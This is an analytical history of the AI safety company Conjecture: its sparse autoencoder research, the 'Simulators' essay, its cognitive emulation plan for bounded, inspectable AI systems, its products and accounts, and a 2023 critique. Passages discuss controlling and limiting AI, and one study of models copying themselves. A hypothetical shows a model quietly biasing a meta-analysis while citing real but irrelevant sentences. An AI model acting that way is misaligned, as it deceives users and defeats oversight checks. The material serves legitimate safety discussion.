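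Conjecture did not pursue the work for long. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described further experiments from January and February 2023 on a language model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. This time the results looked much more like those from the artificial data. By then the company was turning to cognitive emulation, its proposal for building AI from parts that reason in understandable ways. All three researchers had left by June.

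The original code belonged to Conjecture, so outsiders had to write their own. A group of independent researchers reproduced the artificial-data result in June 2023 and released their code. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also reproduced it.

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the method further on real models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They released a first version in September 2023, and Sharkey supervised the project. To score a feature, they had one language model write a description of it from examples and then predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active in new text. Features from sparse autoencoders scored higher on average than neurons or directions from older methods. The team could also more precisely locate the features a model used for a particular task.

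Anthropic published its own study a few weeks later, with Bricken as first author. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, while Conjecture had used about 15 million for its small model. Anthropic's dictionaries ranged from 512 to about 131,000 features. In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

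How much of this Anthropic owed to Conjecture is debatable. Its 2023 study credits the interim reports that preceded the Huben and Cunningham paper, but describes them as independent investigations that responded to Anthropic's own work on superposition. Elhage and colleagues had already described searching for a long list of sparse features as one way to deal with superposition. Bricken had published work in 2022 on networks that learn sparse features, which Sharkey and colleagues cited. But Bricken also commented on a draft of their report and then reproduced its main result. Other researchers have shared the credit more readily. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), for example, cites the Conjecture report alongside the Anthropic and Huben papers as a source of the method.

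Sharkey estimated in a review that the report brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. Sharkey co-wrote the report and so is not a neutral judge, but the estimate is modest and fits the history. Conjecture helped researchers make faster progress on a problem that Anthropic had posed and was already working on. This falls well short of course-setting as Ord described it, but it is a respectable result for a few months' work by three people.

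Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew as more people tested them. In a March 2024 experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello, they recovered only 9 of 180 features that describe the state of the board. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* compared trained language models with models whose weights were random, and found that autoencoders scored about equally well on both by the usual measures of quality. Since a random model has learned nothing, a good score cannot by itself show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

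Google DeepMind had invested heavily in the technique and in 2024 released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported disappointing results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which fits a single direction to labeled examples, did almost perfectly, even on types of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built from autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The task suited probes, however, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples of it. The experiment could not measure whether an autoencoder might reveal a feature nobody had thought to look for, which is much of the technique's appeal.

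Sparse autoencoders remain a common tool in 2026, despite well-known faults. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* says that they are effective but take a lot of computation, and that they introduce errors because they only approximate the original model. Researchers have returned to Conjecture's method of testing them on artificial data with known features. Earlier tests were mostly small, and each group used its own data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data with more than 10,000 features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, so that researchers can compare designs on the same problem.

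Sharkey and Braun moved in 2023 to the newly founded Apollo Research, where they kept working on the problem. Sharkey had come to think that autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the model uses. At Apollo they tried to correct this by training autoencoders to preserve the model's final output as well as its activations. They later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, where they have worked on splitting a model's weights into simple parts, few of which matter for any one input. Millidge was also in Apollo's founding group and then co-founded Zyphra, which trains its own AI models. Sid Black joined the British government's AI Security Institute, and in 2025 was the first author of a study of whether AI models could copy themselves without human help.

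### "Simulators"

*Simulators* (janus, 2022), Conjecture's best-known essay on language models, asked what kind of thing a model like GPT-3 is. It appeared in September and contained no experiments. Writers on AI risk had mostly imagined an agent, a system that pursues its own goal, though some had also discussed oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out orders. The essay argued that GPT did not fit any of these descriptions well.

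Before it is trained further to be an assistant, a language model only predicts the next word. To generate text, a program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In janus's terms, the model is a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics, and the characters and situations in the text are simulacra, comparable to the things that obey those laws. The same model can produce a villain and the detective who catches him, and both can disappear when the scene changes.

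Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the model's own limit. If so, a plan to rob a bank in the model's output would be evidence about the simulated character, but would tell us little about whether the model itself has goals. The distinction matters for safety research because a dangerous character might appear in response to one prompt but not the next.

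In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, preferred to call the models predictors. He argued that a model does not run one particular simulation. If a news story begins with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, a good model will assign a high probability to the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as the source. It will not be able to identify the writer or the date with certainty, so its predictions will average over the possibilities.

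Greenblatt's other argument was that a model can have a low error on its training task, predicting text, and still generate unrealistic simulations. If a model were altered so that it always gave a 1 percent chance of coming next to a new symbol that never occurs in real text, its predictions of real text would get only slightly worse. But a 1,000-word text that it generated would contain the symbol with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 percent. After the symbol appeared, the model could do anything without affecting its training score, because training text never contains the symbol.

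Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related point that predicting a writer can require more intelligence than the writer had. For example, a web page might list a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer could have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the number, which is far harder. Calling the model a simulator of people can therefore make its potential abilities seem too limited.

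Defenders of the essay replied that critics took the word "simulation" too literally. They understood it to mean that the text changes over time and the model supplies the rule for the next step, without containing a replica of the world. Greenblatt accepted this interpretation but thought it uninformative, because almost any process fits the description if its entire history counts as its current state. Beth Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, likewise doubted that the term added much to saying that models predict the next word. But one reader wrote that the essay had cleared up mistaken views many people held about GPT, and Greenblatt agreed that it had probably improved thinking on LessWrong on average. Conjecture's founders had been less impressed with the essay in their November retrospective.

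ChatGPT appeared less than three months after the essay and made part of it look dated. OpenAI had trained it further to give answers that people rated highly, so its probabilities were no longer simply estimates of how a text would continue. It also behaved much like the oracle that janus had said GPT was not. But the distinction between a model and its characters still applied, since one could regard the helpful assistant as a character that the extra training had made the default. Anthropic adopted a version of this view in 2026 as its "persona selection model", which explains much of an AI assistant's behavior by the traits of the character it plays. The company did not claim the idea was original and credited janus and five other sources, one of them also from 2022.

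## The switch to cognitive emulation

On February 25, 2023, Conjecture announced that its main safety proposal would now be cognitive emulation (CoEm), which meant building AI systems out of parts that reason in human-like, understandable ways. The announcement, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), proposed only to make these systems bounded, meaning that their builders could say in advance what the systems could not do. They would not be aligned, and a careless or malicious user could still cause great harm with them.

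### Why Conjecture left interpretability

The announcement did not argue against interpretability, and it named Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, among several people who had proposed similar ideas. But the founders had concluded in November that their interpretability work had been of little practical use, and they could no longer afford to pursue several agendas at once. In *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Leahy said that Conjecture was committed to a mission and not to any particular method.

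He gave more general reasons in a talk at MIT in March 2023, later posted as *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*. His technical argument was that an advanced AI would do much of its thinking outside the neural network, by keeping notes, running programs and learning from the results. A researcher who understood every computation inside the network would still need a model of everything it interacted with, much as someone who could read an accountant's brain would also need to see the spreadsheets.

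One reader replied that moving data in and out of a network would be too slow, so an AI would be better off improving itself internally. Leahy strongly disagreed but acknowledged that he might be wrong. He has been right about this so far, since AI agents in 2026 rely heavily on files, search engines and other programs.

He argued on political grounds that companies would use a better understanding of neural networks to make them more powerful, and that they had no incentive to accept more oversight. He called the work of Olah's team brilliant but very early, and thought it was helping Anthropic's image more than safety.

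Both arguments also count against cognitive emulation. Conjecture's systems would contain language models that someone would still have to understand, and a competitor could copy a readable design and remove its limits. One reader of the announcement guessed that the new agenda would be mostly interpretability research. Leahy's reasons therefore support doing other work besides interpretability, but they do not show that a safety company should stop doing it.

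Others had similar doubts. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* listed cognitive emulation among the alternatives to interpretability, though a commenter objected that it asserted their value without argument. Interpretability research continued, and Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described rapid innovation and a fast-growing number of successes. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and now chose problems on which it could test its progress. His team shared some of Conjecture's disappointment but responded by changing how it did interpretability.

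### The argument for bounded systems

Conjecture's case started from the claim that nobody can yet align a general AI that is more capable than people. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that he did not know how to do it or even where to start. He defined an aligned system as one that does what its users really want even when they make a mistake. If a user asks it to shoot him in the foot, it refuses and brings him flowers. Leahy said a CoEm system given the same request would take off the user's whole leg, so it would not be aligned in this sense.

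The next claim was that a bounded system is easier to build safely. Developers usually find out what a language model can do only after training it, and users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as it grows, but this does not tell them which abilities will appear, so they may not notice when a harmless system becomes dangerous. If they knew a system's limits in advance, they could stop before it became dangerous.

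Conjecture wanted to make its systems' limits knowable by building them to reason the way people do. People have long experience of what other people can do, and laws and institutions assume roughly human abilities. As a test, Conjecture proposed that it should be possible to replace some of the people in any organization with CoEm systems without greatly changing how the organization behaves. The company thought the failures of human reasoning were familiar, but it did not think human reasoning was inherently safe.

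Finally, the systems had to be useful. Conjecture hoped that careful users could direct them at hard scientific problems, including alignment, and solve these before anyone deployed a dangerous AGI. Leahy wanted to give one person the equivalent of a thousand capable assistants without creating a mind a thousand times smarter. A CoEm system should not be able to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented.

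The main obstacle was what Conjecture called "Magic", computation that works without anyone understanding how. Most of modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some of it, but wanted to use as little as possible and to record where it was and why. It modeled this approach on the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default. A programmer who needs an exception has to mark that part of the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

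"Emulation" had its usual meaning in computing. A program that emulates an old games console must reproduce what the console did but need not simulate its chips. Conjecture likewise wanted to use neural networks or ordinary code to reproduce steps of human thought, not to simulate neurons. People were supposed to be able to trust a CoEm system because they could inspect it. A simulated brain would still be a black box, and people would trust it only because they trusted the copying process to produce something that acted like the original person.

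Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, published in July 2023, turned these ideas into design rules. The company would avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and systems whose behavior came entirely from automatic training on results. It would build libraries of small "AI macros" for human-level tasks, use language models sparingly and keep a person involved. If this worked, the systems would no longer do unexpected things on their own, so the main remaining danger would be people misusing them.

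### A research question in small steps

Suppose someone asks a single end-to-end model whether free school breakfasts improve test scores, and it returns a page of text with citations. If the user asks why it gave little weight to a certain study, it will offer a plausible reason, but that reason is just more generated text. Leahy pointed out that if you delete such an explanation and ask again, you may get a completely different one. He wanted a "causal trace", a record of the steps that actually produced the answer, with the evidence for each.

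Conjecture did not publish a complete system of this kind, but its principles suggest a design like the following.

1. A researcher writes down which studies count, such as those with a control group and at least 100 pupils.
2. Ordinary code searches a fixed database and saves the 200 abstracts it finds.
3. A language model receives one abstract at a time and answers yes or no, with a quoted sentence as evidence. Code checks that the sentence is in the abstract and stores it in a log.
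4. For each study that passes, a language model copies out the measured effect and its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Code checks that both numbers appear in the paper, and a person reviews a sample.
5. Ordinary code computes a weighted average of the effects.

If study *i* has effect eᵢ and standard error sᵢ, a common choice of weight is wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², and the average is

(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

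Suppose only two studies pass, one with an effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.05, the other with an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.02. Their weights are 400 and 2,500, so the weighted average is (40 + 50)/2,900, or about 0.03. A reader surprised by this low figure can see that the second study has most of the weight, and can follow the log back to the paper and the sentence that got it included.

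The program around the model can keep it from accessing the web, remembering earlier abstracts or running code. It can also cap the number of calls and restrict what one step passes to the next. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 200 answers carry at most 200 bits, whereas a page of free text can carry thousands. A model that receives one abstract and returns one bit has little opportunity to carry out a plan of its own.

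But nobody knows how the model chooses between yes and no. It might tend to reject studies with unwelcome results and support each rejection with a real sentence that had nothing to do with the decision. The code would confirm that the sentence exists, but not that it was the reason for the rejection. Even yes-or-no answers can then bias the conclusion. If five equally precise studies find an effect of +0.1 and five find −0.1, the average is zero. If the model wrongly drops three of the negative studies, the average rises to 0.3/7, or about 0.04. People could catch this by checking a sample of the rejections, but their time is expensive and they would have to look for the right pattern.

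The anonymous critics of 2023 thought cognitive emulation resembled process-based supervision, in which trainers reward a model for good reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, correct final answers. The two can be combined, but they control different things. Supervision changes what a model learns. The trained model still generates its own written steps, and it may reach its answer in some other way. In the breakfast example, the program fixes the order of the steps and the information available to each, so the final average can depend only on what the earlier steps passed on. The reasoning inside each step can still be as hidden as in a supervised model.

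### Can people follow and limit human-like reasoning?

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, objected that scientists often follow a hunch they cannot explain and construct the orderly argument afterwards to convince others. Leahy largely agreed. He thought it would take something like 50 years of research to rebuild intuition from understandable parts, so language models would have to supply it for now. He wanted to emulate the rest of science, which he thought people underrated: how researchers write things down, teach them, and check and build on each other's work.

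Leahy used his own computer as evidence. No one person understands all of it, but the thousands of people who made it had to explain their parts to one another in ordinary language, diagrams and code. Language carries much less information than a brain processes, so whatever people communicate to one another has to be fairly simple. Leahy concluded that people can build very complex technology using only steps they can follow.

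This is a good argument that understandable reasoning can achieve a great deal, but a weaker argument for safety. The engineers who built the computer could not read each other's minds either, and they relied partly on contracts, reputations and the law to keep one another honest. Language models have no careers to lose, so their honesty would depend entirely on the checks between steps.

Conjecture had said it wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A chess player on LessWrong answered that most of his skill was a feel for good moves that he had acquired through practice and could not put into words. He thought AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, played in much the same way. If he was right, a program that was good at chess for the same reasons as humans would consist mostly of Magic.

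*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* raised the separate problem that understanding a system now may not reveal what it will be able to do later. A complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain might tell us everything the child can do today, but not what that person will be able to do at 30. One of the three writers added that both people and advanced AIs can in principle carry out any computation. How long they take and how many mistakes they make matter more, and these may be just as hard to forecast for a system we can understand.

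A builder could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the system fixed. The breakfast program does not learn between runs, so its limits don't change. But a system that has to make new scientific discoveries will need to learn, try things and write new programs. A large enough collection of simple programs can also do things that none of them can do alone.

Leahy accepted that a user could easily break the limits. He gave the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, letting it set its own subgoals, use tools and feed the results into its next prompt. If someone put a CoEm system in such a loop and told it to invent nanotechnology, its guarantees would no longer hold. He also expected that people would be tempted to remove the guarantees, because doing so would often make a system stronger. He proposed keeping such systems secret, with security as strict as a government's,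 and having users follow a long manual of things not to do. Conjecture conceded the same point in a footnote. It had stated that CoEms would limit AI systems, and the footnote corrected this to say they would "allow the user to limit" them.

The company also expected that it could direct its systems to any task, much as an employer can pay people to do many kinds of work, while leaving out human emotions and desires. The three readers doubted this. They argued that pay usually changes what people find worth doing, not what they ultimately want, and that it would be very hard to change the goals of a neighbor as clever and powerful as you are. Their objection is weaker if the system has no lasting goals of its own, as Leahy intended, but Conjecture still had to demonstrate that.

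### Would the systems be useful in time?

*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asked whether a machine that reasons like a person still counts as human-level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours. Social institutions depend on limits that nobody planned. For example, an authoritarian government can often suppress a protest while it is small, because people need time to organize. Systems that could coordinate much faster would change this, whether or not anyone could follow their reasoning.

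Another critic argued that running one human-level system at human speed achieves no more than hiring someone. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do a million person-years of work in a year, but the critic said that together they would be a completely different kind of system, and their builders would have to show that the whole system was safe.

Leahy had partly anticipated this. Greenberg pointed out that even old chess computers were superhuman in one respect, and Leahy agreed that "no smarter than a human" was a poor description. He preferred to say that CoEm systems would solve problems the way people do, and expected them to outperform people simply because they would not sleep or have emotional problems. This clarified the definition but did not resolve the critic's dilemma, because the more work the systems did, the less people's experience of other people would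 help predict the result.

It was also unclear whether such systems could compete. Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI would be slower, and drew a comparison to chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had needed much special-purpose human work but was far weaker than AlphaZero, in some ways a simpler system. A reader noted that researchers had tried for decades to build AI from structured parts, and had succeeded only after switching to what Conjecture called Magic.

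Long chains of steps also accumulate errors. If a task has 20 steps, each correct 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If checks catch nine out of ten errors and someone corrects them, the figure rises to about 90 percent (0.995²⁰). But someone has to design and pay for every check, so a general model that gets the answer right in one attempt will usually be cheaper.

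When Conjecture later published a more detailed plan, one reader rejected its starting point, suggesting that a model might be safe enough if it followed instructions well, even without perfect alignment or fully honest reasoning. The reader thought that nobody yet knew whether this was true, but that relying on it offered better odds than hoping the rest of the world would slow down. Leahy replied that cognitive emulation was already a compromise, the bare minimum that would let researchers learn from experiments safely. He thought more optimistic plans would work only if some lucky fact about AI turned out to be true.

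Conjecture had withheld the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Some readers could not tell what the company planned to do, and one asked why it would keep methods for controlling AI from the people who most needed them. The secrecy made some sense if, as Leahy believed, a few changes could turn a controlled system into a more dangerous one. But it also meant that outsiders could not check whether the idea was feasible. The anonymous critics suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers.

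Conjecture responded to *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* by promising a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. When someone later asked whether the answers were still coming, no one replied. Leahy's interview that June covered some of the same topics but did not include a concrete experiment, one of the main things the three readers had asked for.

One reader, whose expectations of Conjecture had fallen sharply after the announcement, argued that a small group contributes most by producing components that others can use, such as Conjecture's interpretability work and its essay on simulators. The reader thought cognitive emulation was disconnected from everyone else's research, so it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader replied that nobody knew how to solve alignment, and that the field needed ideas that would probably fail but might work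 very well.

It can be reasonable for one team in a field to make a long bet, particularly if no one else will. But Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report was useful to others even though the company soon dropped the subject, because they could repeat the experiment and improve on it. If the company abandoned cognitive emulation before it worked, it would leave much less for anyone to build on.

### From cognitive emulation to "cognitive software"

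Conjecture published its fullest account of the plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), on December 2, 2024. It divided the work into five phases, with cognitive emulation last. Leahy and Alfour now described AI mainly as a software problem. They used "cognitive software" for tasks that you could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not yet write as ordinary code.

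Leahy and Alfour compared AI development to a former Oracle employee's online account of the company's database. The code was so tangled that engineers had to run millions of tests after changing a single line. They argued that AI was worse because Oracle's engineers could at least test each part separately, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers in a neural network.

The first phase was basic infrastructure. The two founders wrote that poor tools had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had, so Conjecture had built Tactics, a platform where users could write short programs that called a language model and immediately make them available over the web. The simplest example was a one-line program that prompted a model to name a random fluffy mammal.

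The next phase was a programming language called CTAC, for Cognitive Tactics. It borrowed ideas from Ltac, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Ltac has a command that tries a step and restores the previous state if the step fails. This is awkward to do in most languages, and useful when a language model might fail at any point. Leahy and Alfour wanted to add commands that would let a system comment on a record of its recent work, or turn that record into a reusable program.

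The third phase was to combine many small programs into a large system that people could still understand. The inspiration was Voyager, a research system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 controlled the game only through short programs it wrote, called skills, which Voyager saved and reused in later, harder tasks. Most of what Voyager learned was therefore stored in code that people could read. They could review a skill before it ran, stop it while it ran, or examine the record afterwards.

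Voyager also showed how this can go wrong. Early in one run it wrote sensible general skills, such as one for making a chest. Later it wrote narrow ones, including a second version of a program to mine exactly five pieces of coal. Every skill was readable, but a library of near-duplicates becomes hard to understand as a whole. Leahy and Alfour considered this the main problem of the phase and proposed controlling it with better programming languages, debugging tools and measures of complexity.

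Only the fourth phase dealt with the opacity of the language models themselves. The founders wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what else it had learned, and undo the change if necessary. Ideally they would start from an "empty language model", which had learned the patterns of language but no facts. They could not afford to train one, so they worked on adjusting existing models. When a reader asked why training one would be expensive, Leahy said he lacked the computing power and staff. The reader then suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might be able to start.

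Leahy and Alfour described cognitive emulation itself briefly. The aim was to collect the techniques experts use, such as ways of attacking a mathematical proof, and turn them into programs others could reuse. They had much more to say about what human cognition is and how to reproduce it, but left that for "another day".

Leahy said he was most confident about the first three phases of the roadmap, which were the closest to ordinary software engineering. The claim that people could say in advance what a system could not do depended much more on the last two phases, because limits on the surrounding program do not explain how the model itself reasons.

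By the end of 2024 Conjecture had a working platform, an early version of CTAC, and some debugging tools that it had not released. That December it published instructions for building a simple text game with Tactics, and a copy of Infinite Craft, a game in which players combine words to make new ones. These demonstrations showed that people could use the tools to make small applications, but did not test whether anyone could predict or limit a system's abilities.

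Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on the fourth phase but gave no measurements. A fair test would have compared a CoEm system with an ordinary language model on the same tasks, measuring accuracy, cost and the time people needed to find mistakes. Outsiders could also have tried to make the CoEm system do something its builders had said it could not do. Without such results, the central claim was still a hypothesis almost two years after the company reorganized its research around it.

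One reader asked what had happened to the alignment part of the plan. Leahy answered that he expected cognitive emulation to make the usual alignment problems irrelevant rather than solve them. Builders could choose not to build a system whose behavior they could not predict. The reader pointed out that developers often give up readability to gain capability, and Leahy replied that this was a political choice and ultimately a matter for governance. The technical plan could therefore work and still fail to make the world safer, unless governments restricted the more powerful alternatives.

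### The bet and the agents of 2026

In July 2023, Conjecture described the risky "default" path for AI as building a very capable general model, tuning it for as much power as possible, running it as an agent and connecting it to tools. The industry took this path. As of late 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

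Leahy had predicted much of this. He told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that AutoGPT was still primitive but that making it and similar systems powerful was only a matter of engineering. He also expected people to connect such systems to everything they could and dismissed the older assumption that developers would keep an advanced AI off the internet.

Agents acquired some of the features Conjecture wanted. They write code that people can read, keep records of what they do, and often run with restricted access to files and networks. But these measures restrict what a capable model can reach, whereas Conjecture wanted builders to know what the system was incapable of doing. Developers still learn most of what a new model can do by testing it after training.

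Leahy had also warned that a sufficiently powerful agent without strong guarantees of alignment would kill everyone within a few years of being turned on. The agents of 2026 have no such guarantees, and no catastrophe of that kind has happened. This is weak evidence against him, because he did not say how powerful an agent would have to be. There is stronger evidence against his hope that a slower, more understandable design could become a practical alternative. General agents improved with each new model, and customers could use them without first breaking the work into small steps and writing checks for each step.

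## Conjecture's products, finances and closure

Conjecture released its first product, an automatic transcription service called Verbalize, in early 2023 and sold it online to individual users. The anonymous critics had the impression that Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper. They knew of no detailed comparison and thought it was too early to expect commercial success. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products.

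Transcription had no particular connection to safety, so Verbalize could help the research only by earning money. Otter, Fireflies and Gong already sold similar tools. The critics also argued that a competitor could copy any more original product and improve on it with the most advanced models available. Conjecture would then have to train such models itself, which would add to the race between AI companies, or pay its rivals for theirs.

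By November 2024, Conjecture was selling to businesses. An "Applications Team" turned its research into tools and worked with each client to install them. Clients' programmers could also call Conjecture's software from their own. The company promised clients that their data would stay private and that they could review every step of an automated process. This was much closer to the research, because the readable steps of cognitive emulation were now a selling point.

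According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online digest of Leahy's public statements, Conjecture expected its systems to be worse than the leading chatbots at some creative tasks but hoped they would follow fixed sequences of steps more reliably. A firm that processes thousands of similar documents might well accept that trade-off, so there was a plausible market. But custom work takes engineers' time for every new client, so it grows much more slowly than a product anyone can sign up for.

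Leahy and Alfour based their plan for "2025 and beyond" on Tactics, Conjecture's platform for writing small programs around language models. Eight months later, in August 2025, Conjecture was advertising Tactics as "Programming for the AI Era" and was still "looking for new partners" for it. The company's home page named no customers.

### The 2023 critique

The two critics, who said they were experienced in alignment research, published their assessment in June 2023 on a forum for effective altruists. They had already assessed Redwood Research and planned to write about Anthropic next. They sent Conjecture a draft before publication and printed its reply in full. Because they were anonymous, readers could not check their experience or whether they had a stake in the outcome.

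The critics' first complaint was that Conjecture's research was poor. They thought all of its public research combined would fall short of a workshop paper, a type of conference paper that does not have to be very novel. They objected to unstated assumptions, selective evidence and isolated observations that the company had not followed up. They preferred two papers from Redwood, which had also hired mostly people without a background in machine learning research. They partly blamed inexperience. Paul Christiano had helped develop a method for training AI from human preferences before he founded the Alignment Research Center, but the critics knew of nothing comparable by Conjecture's leaders.

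One reader defended Conjecture's work as "hits-based" research, which accepts many failures for the chance of a large success. Conjecture had been running two-week projects and publishing the results as preliminary, so few were meant to be conference papers. The reader thought outsiders should judge such a team by how it searches, since it will have little to show until it finds something. Another reader replied that anyone can claim to be looking for a hit, so defenders had to give reasons to expect one from Conjecture. The critics added that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to support on speculation.

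The first reader had some evidence of course-setting, on a small scale but direct. Conjecture's work on the singular value decomposition and on sparse coding had led several independent researchers to change what they worked on. The critics welcomed this and asked what those researchers had produced. Three months later, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues released their paper on sparse autoencoders in real language models, which built on Conjecture's report. The charge of low quality was therefore too sweeping, though it fairly described much of Conjecture's other work, and Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak.

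The critics were also skeptical of cognitive emulation. They called it extremely challenging and said they could not evaluate it properly while the company withheld the details. This judgment has held up better, since Conjecture never published a test of the central claim.

### Charges about Leahy and the company's honesty

Some of the criticism of Leahy concerned events on the public record. In June 2019, as an undergraduate, he claimed to have replicated GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI was then releasing in stages. His largest model was weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2. Leahy later explained publicly that his evaluation code was faulty, that he had mixed training data with test data, and that he had evaluated the model only halfway through its training. The critics thought this showed he was careless about accuracy, but they acknowledged that he had admitted the mistake and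 that even a partial replication was impressive for a student.

They also objected that he had changed his mind about releasing models. In 2019 he planned to publish his largest model, but others persuaded him to wait, and he released it a week after OpenAI released its own. He argued for open releases at EleutherAI, then adopted strict secrecy at Conjecture. The critics found his arguments for open models plausible but doubted that the secrecy would last. The changes are documented, but whether they show inconsistency or a reasonable response to more capable models depends largely on one's view of open release.

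The critics also charged that EleutherAI had sped up the AI race by helping to create Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's chat server, and the critics understood that he had recruited much of his first team there. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at Stability and the alignment work at Conjecture. EleutherAI did have ties to Stability, but it was Leahy's previous organization, and the critics thought Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

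The most serious charge, based on unnamed sources, was misrepresentation. The critics wrote that Leahy tended to tell people whatever they would find most compelling. One experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. Other sources had told the critics that Conjecture overstated its standing in the field to government officials and was damaging the field's goodwill with policymakers. The critics said they could not give details because of confidentiality, and acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

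A reader who had talked to current and former staff had heard instead that Leahy had been very direct with investors about reducing catastrophic risks. The critics clarified that his pitch had given investors the impression of a company focused mainly on products, and that they were not accusing him of hiding his interest in safety. Both accounts could be true, because Conjecture had openly planned to do research and sell products, and a founder will naturally stress different parts of a plan to different audiences. Outsiders can't tell whether he went further than that without seeing the pitches. The claim about policymakers is just as hard to check, though the British government did invite Leahy to speak at its AI Safety Summit that November.

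Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it was unbalanced, treated mistakes that Leahy had admitted as signs of low integrity, and attacked strategies the company had already dropped. They also alleged that most of it came from their confidential discussions with the Future Fund and its regrantors in August 2022. The critics answered that more than 90 percent of it rested on public information and their own impressions, but they removed a reference to one such conversation and some figures on planned growth. They said the charge of misrepresentation came from other sources.

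The leaders also argued that the quarrel was really about strategy. Conjecture had criticized effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought people accused it of acting unilaterally because of this criticism. The leaders wrote that anyone worried about a race should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. The critics shared some of these concerns but replied that other companies' faults did not excuse Conjecture's.

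The critics ended by recommending most other safety organizations as employers and opposing further funding until Conjecture had dealt with the main concerns. The reader who had defended the company's research initially thought such advice needed very strong evidence. After some discussion, the reader agreed that advice against joining an organization should not need more evidence than advice to join it, and that the critics had been justified in giving theirs but had worded it badly. Another reader, who regarded Leahy as a colleague, found the charges about his character unconvincing but had also been disappointed by most of the company's published research.

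### The accounts

The critics also said that Conjecture had grown before it had results and had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. The company's finances are relevant to both criticisms. Its filed accounts include its assets and debts but omit its sales, as British law allows for small companies. Endole gives the figures for the end of 2024 and the change from a year earlier, and the 2023 column is calculated from these.

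| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at year end | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Total liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Net assets | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

Conjecture's cash fell by £4.8 million in 2024, so any income from its products was far less than its spending. To close the gap, it would have needed, for example, 40,000 more subscribers paying £10 a month or 48 more business contracts worth £100,000 a year, ignoring the cost of serving these customers.

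Liabilities fell by almost £20.8 million, most likely because convertible funding was exchanged for shares. Investors provide this kind of funding in return for a right to shares later, and accountants often record it as a debt until the shares replace it. Conjecture cannot have repaid the money from its own resources, because everything it owned at the end of 2023 was worth less than half that amount. If the whole £20.8 million moved from debt to shareholders' funds, no cash changed hands, and Conjecture lost about £4.6 million in the year even though its net assets improved by £16.2 million.

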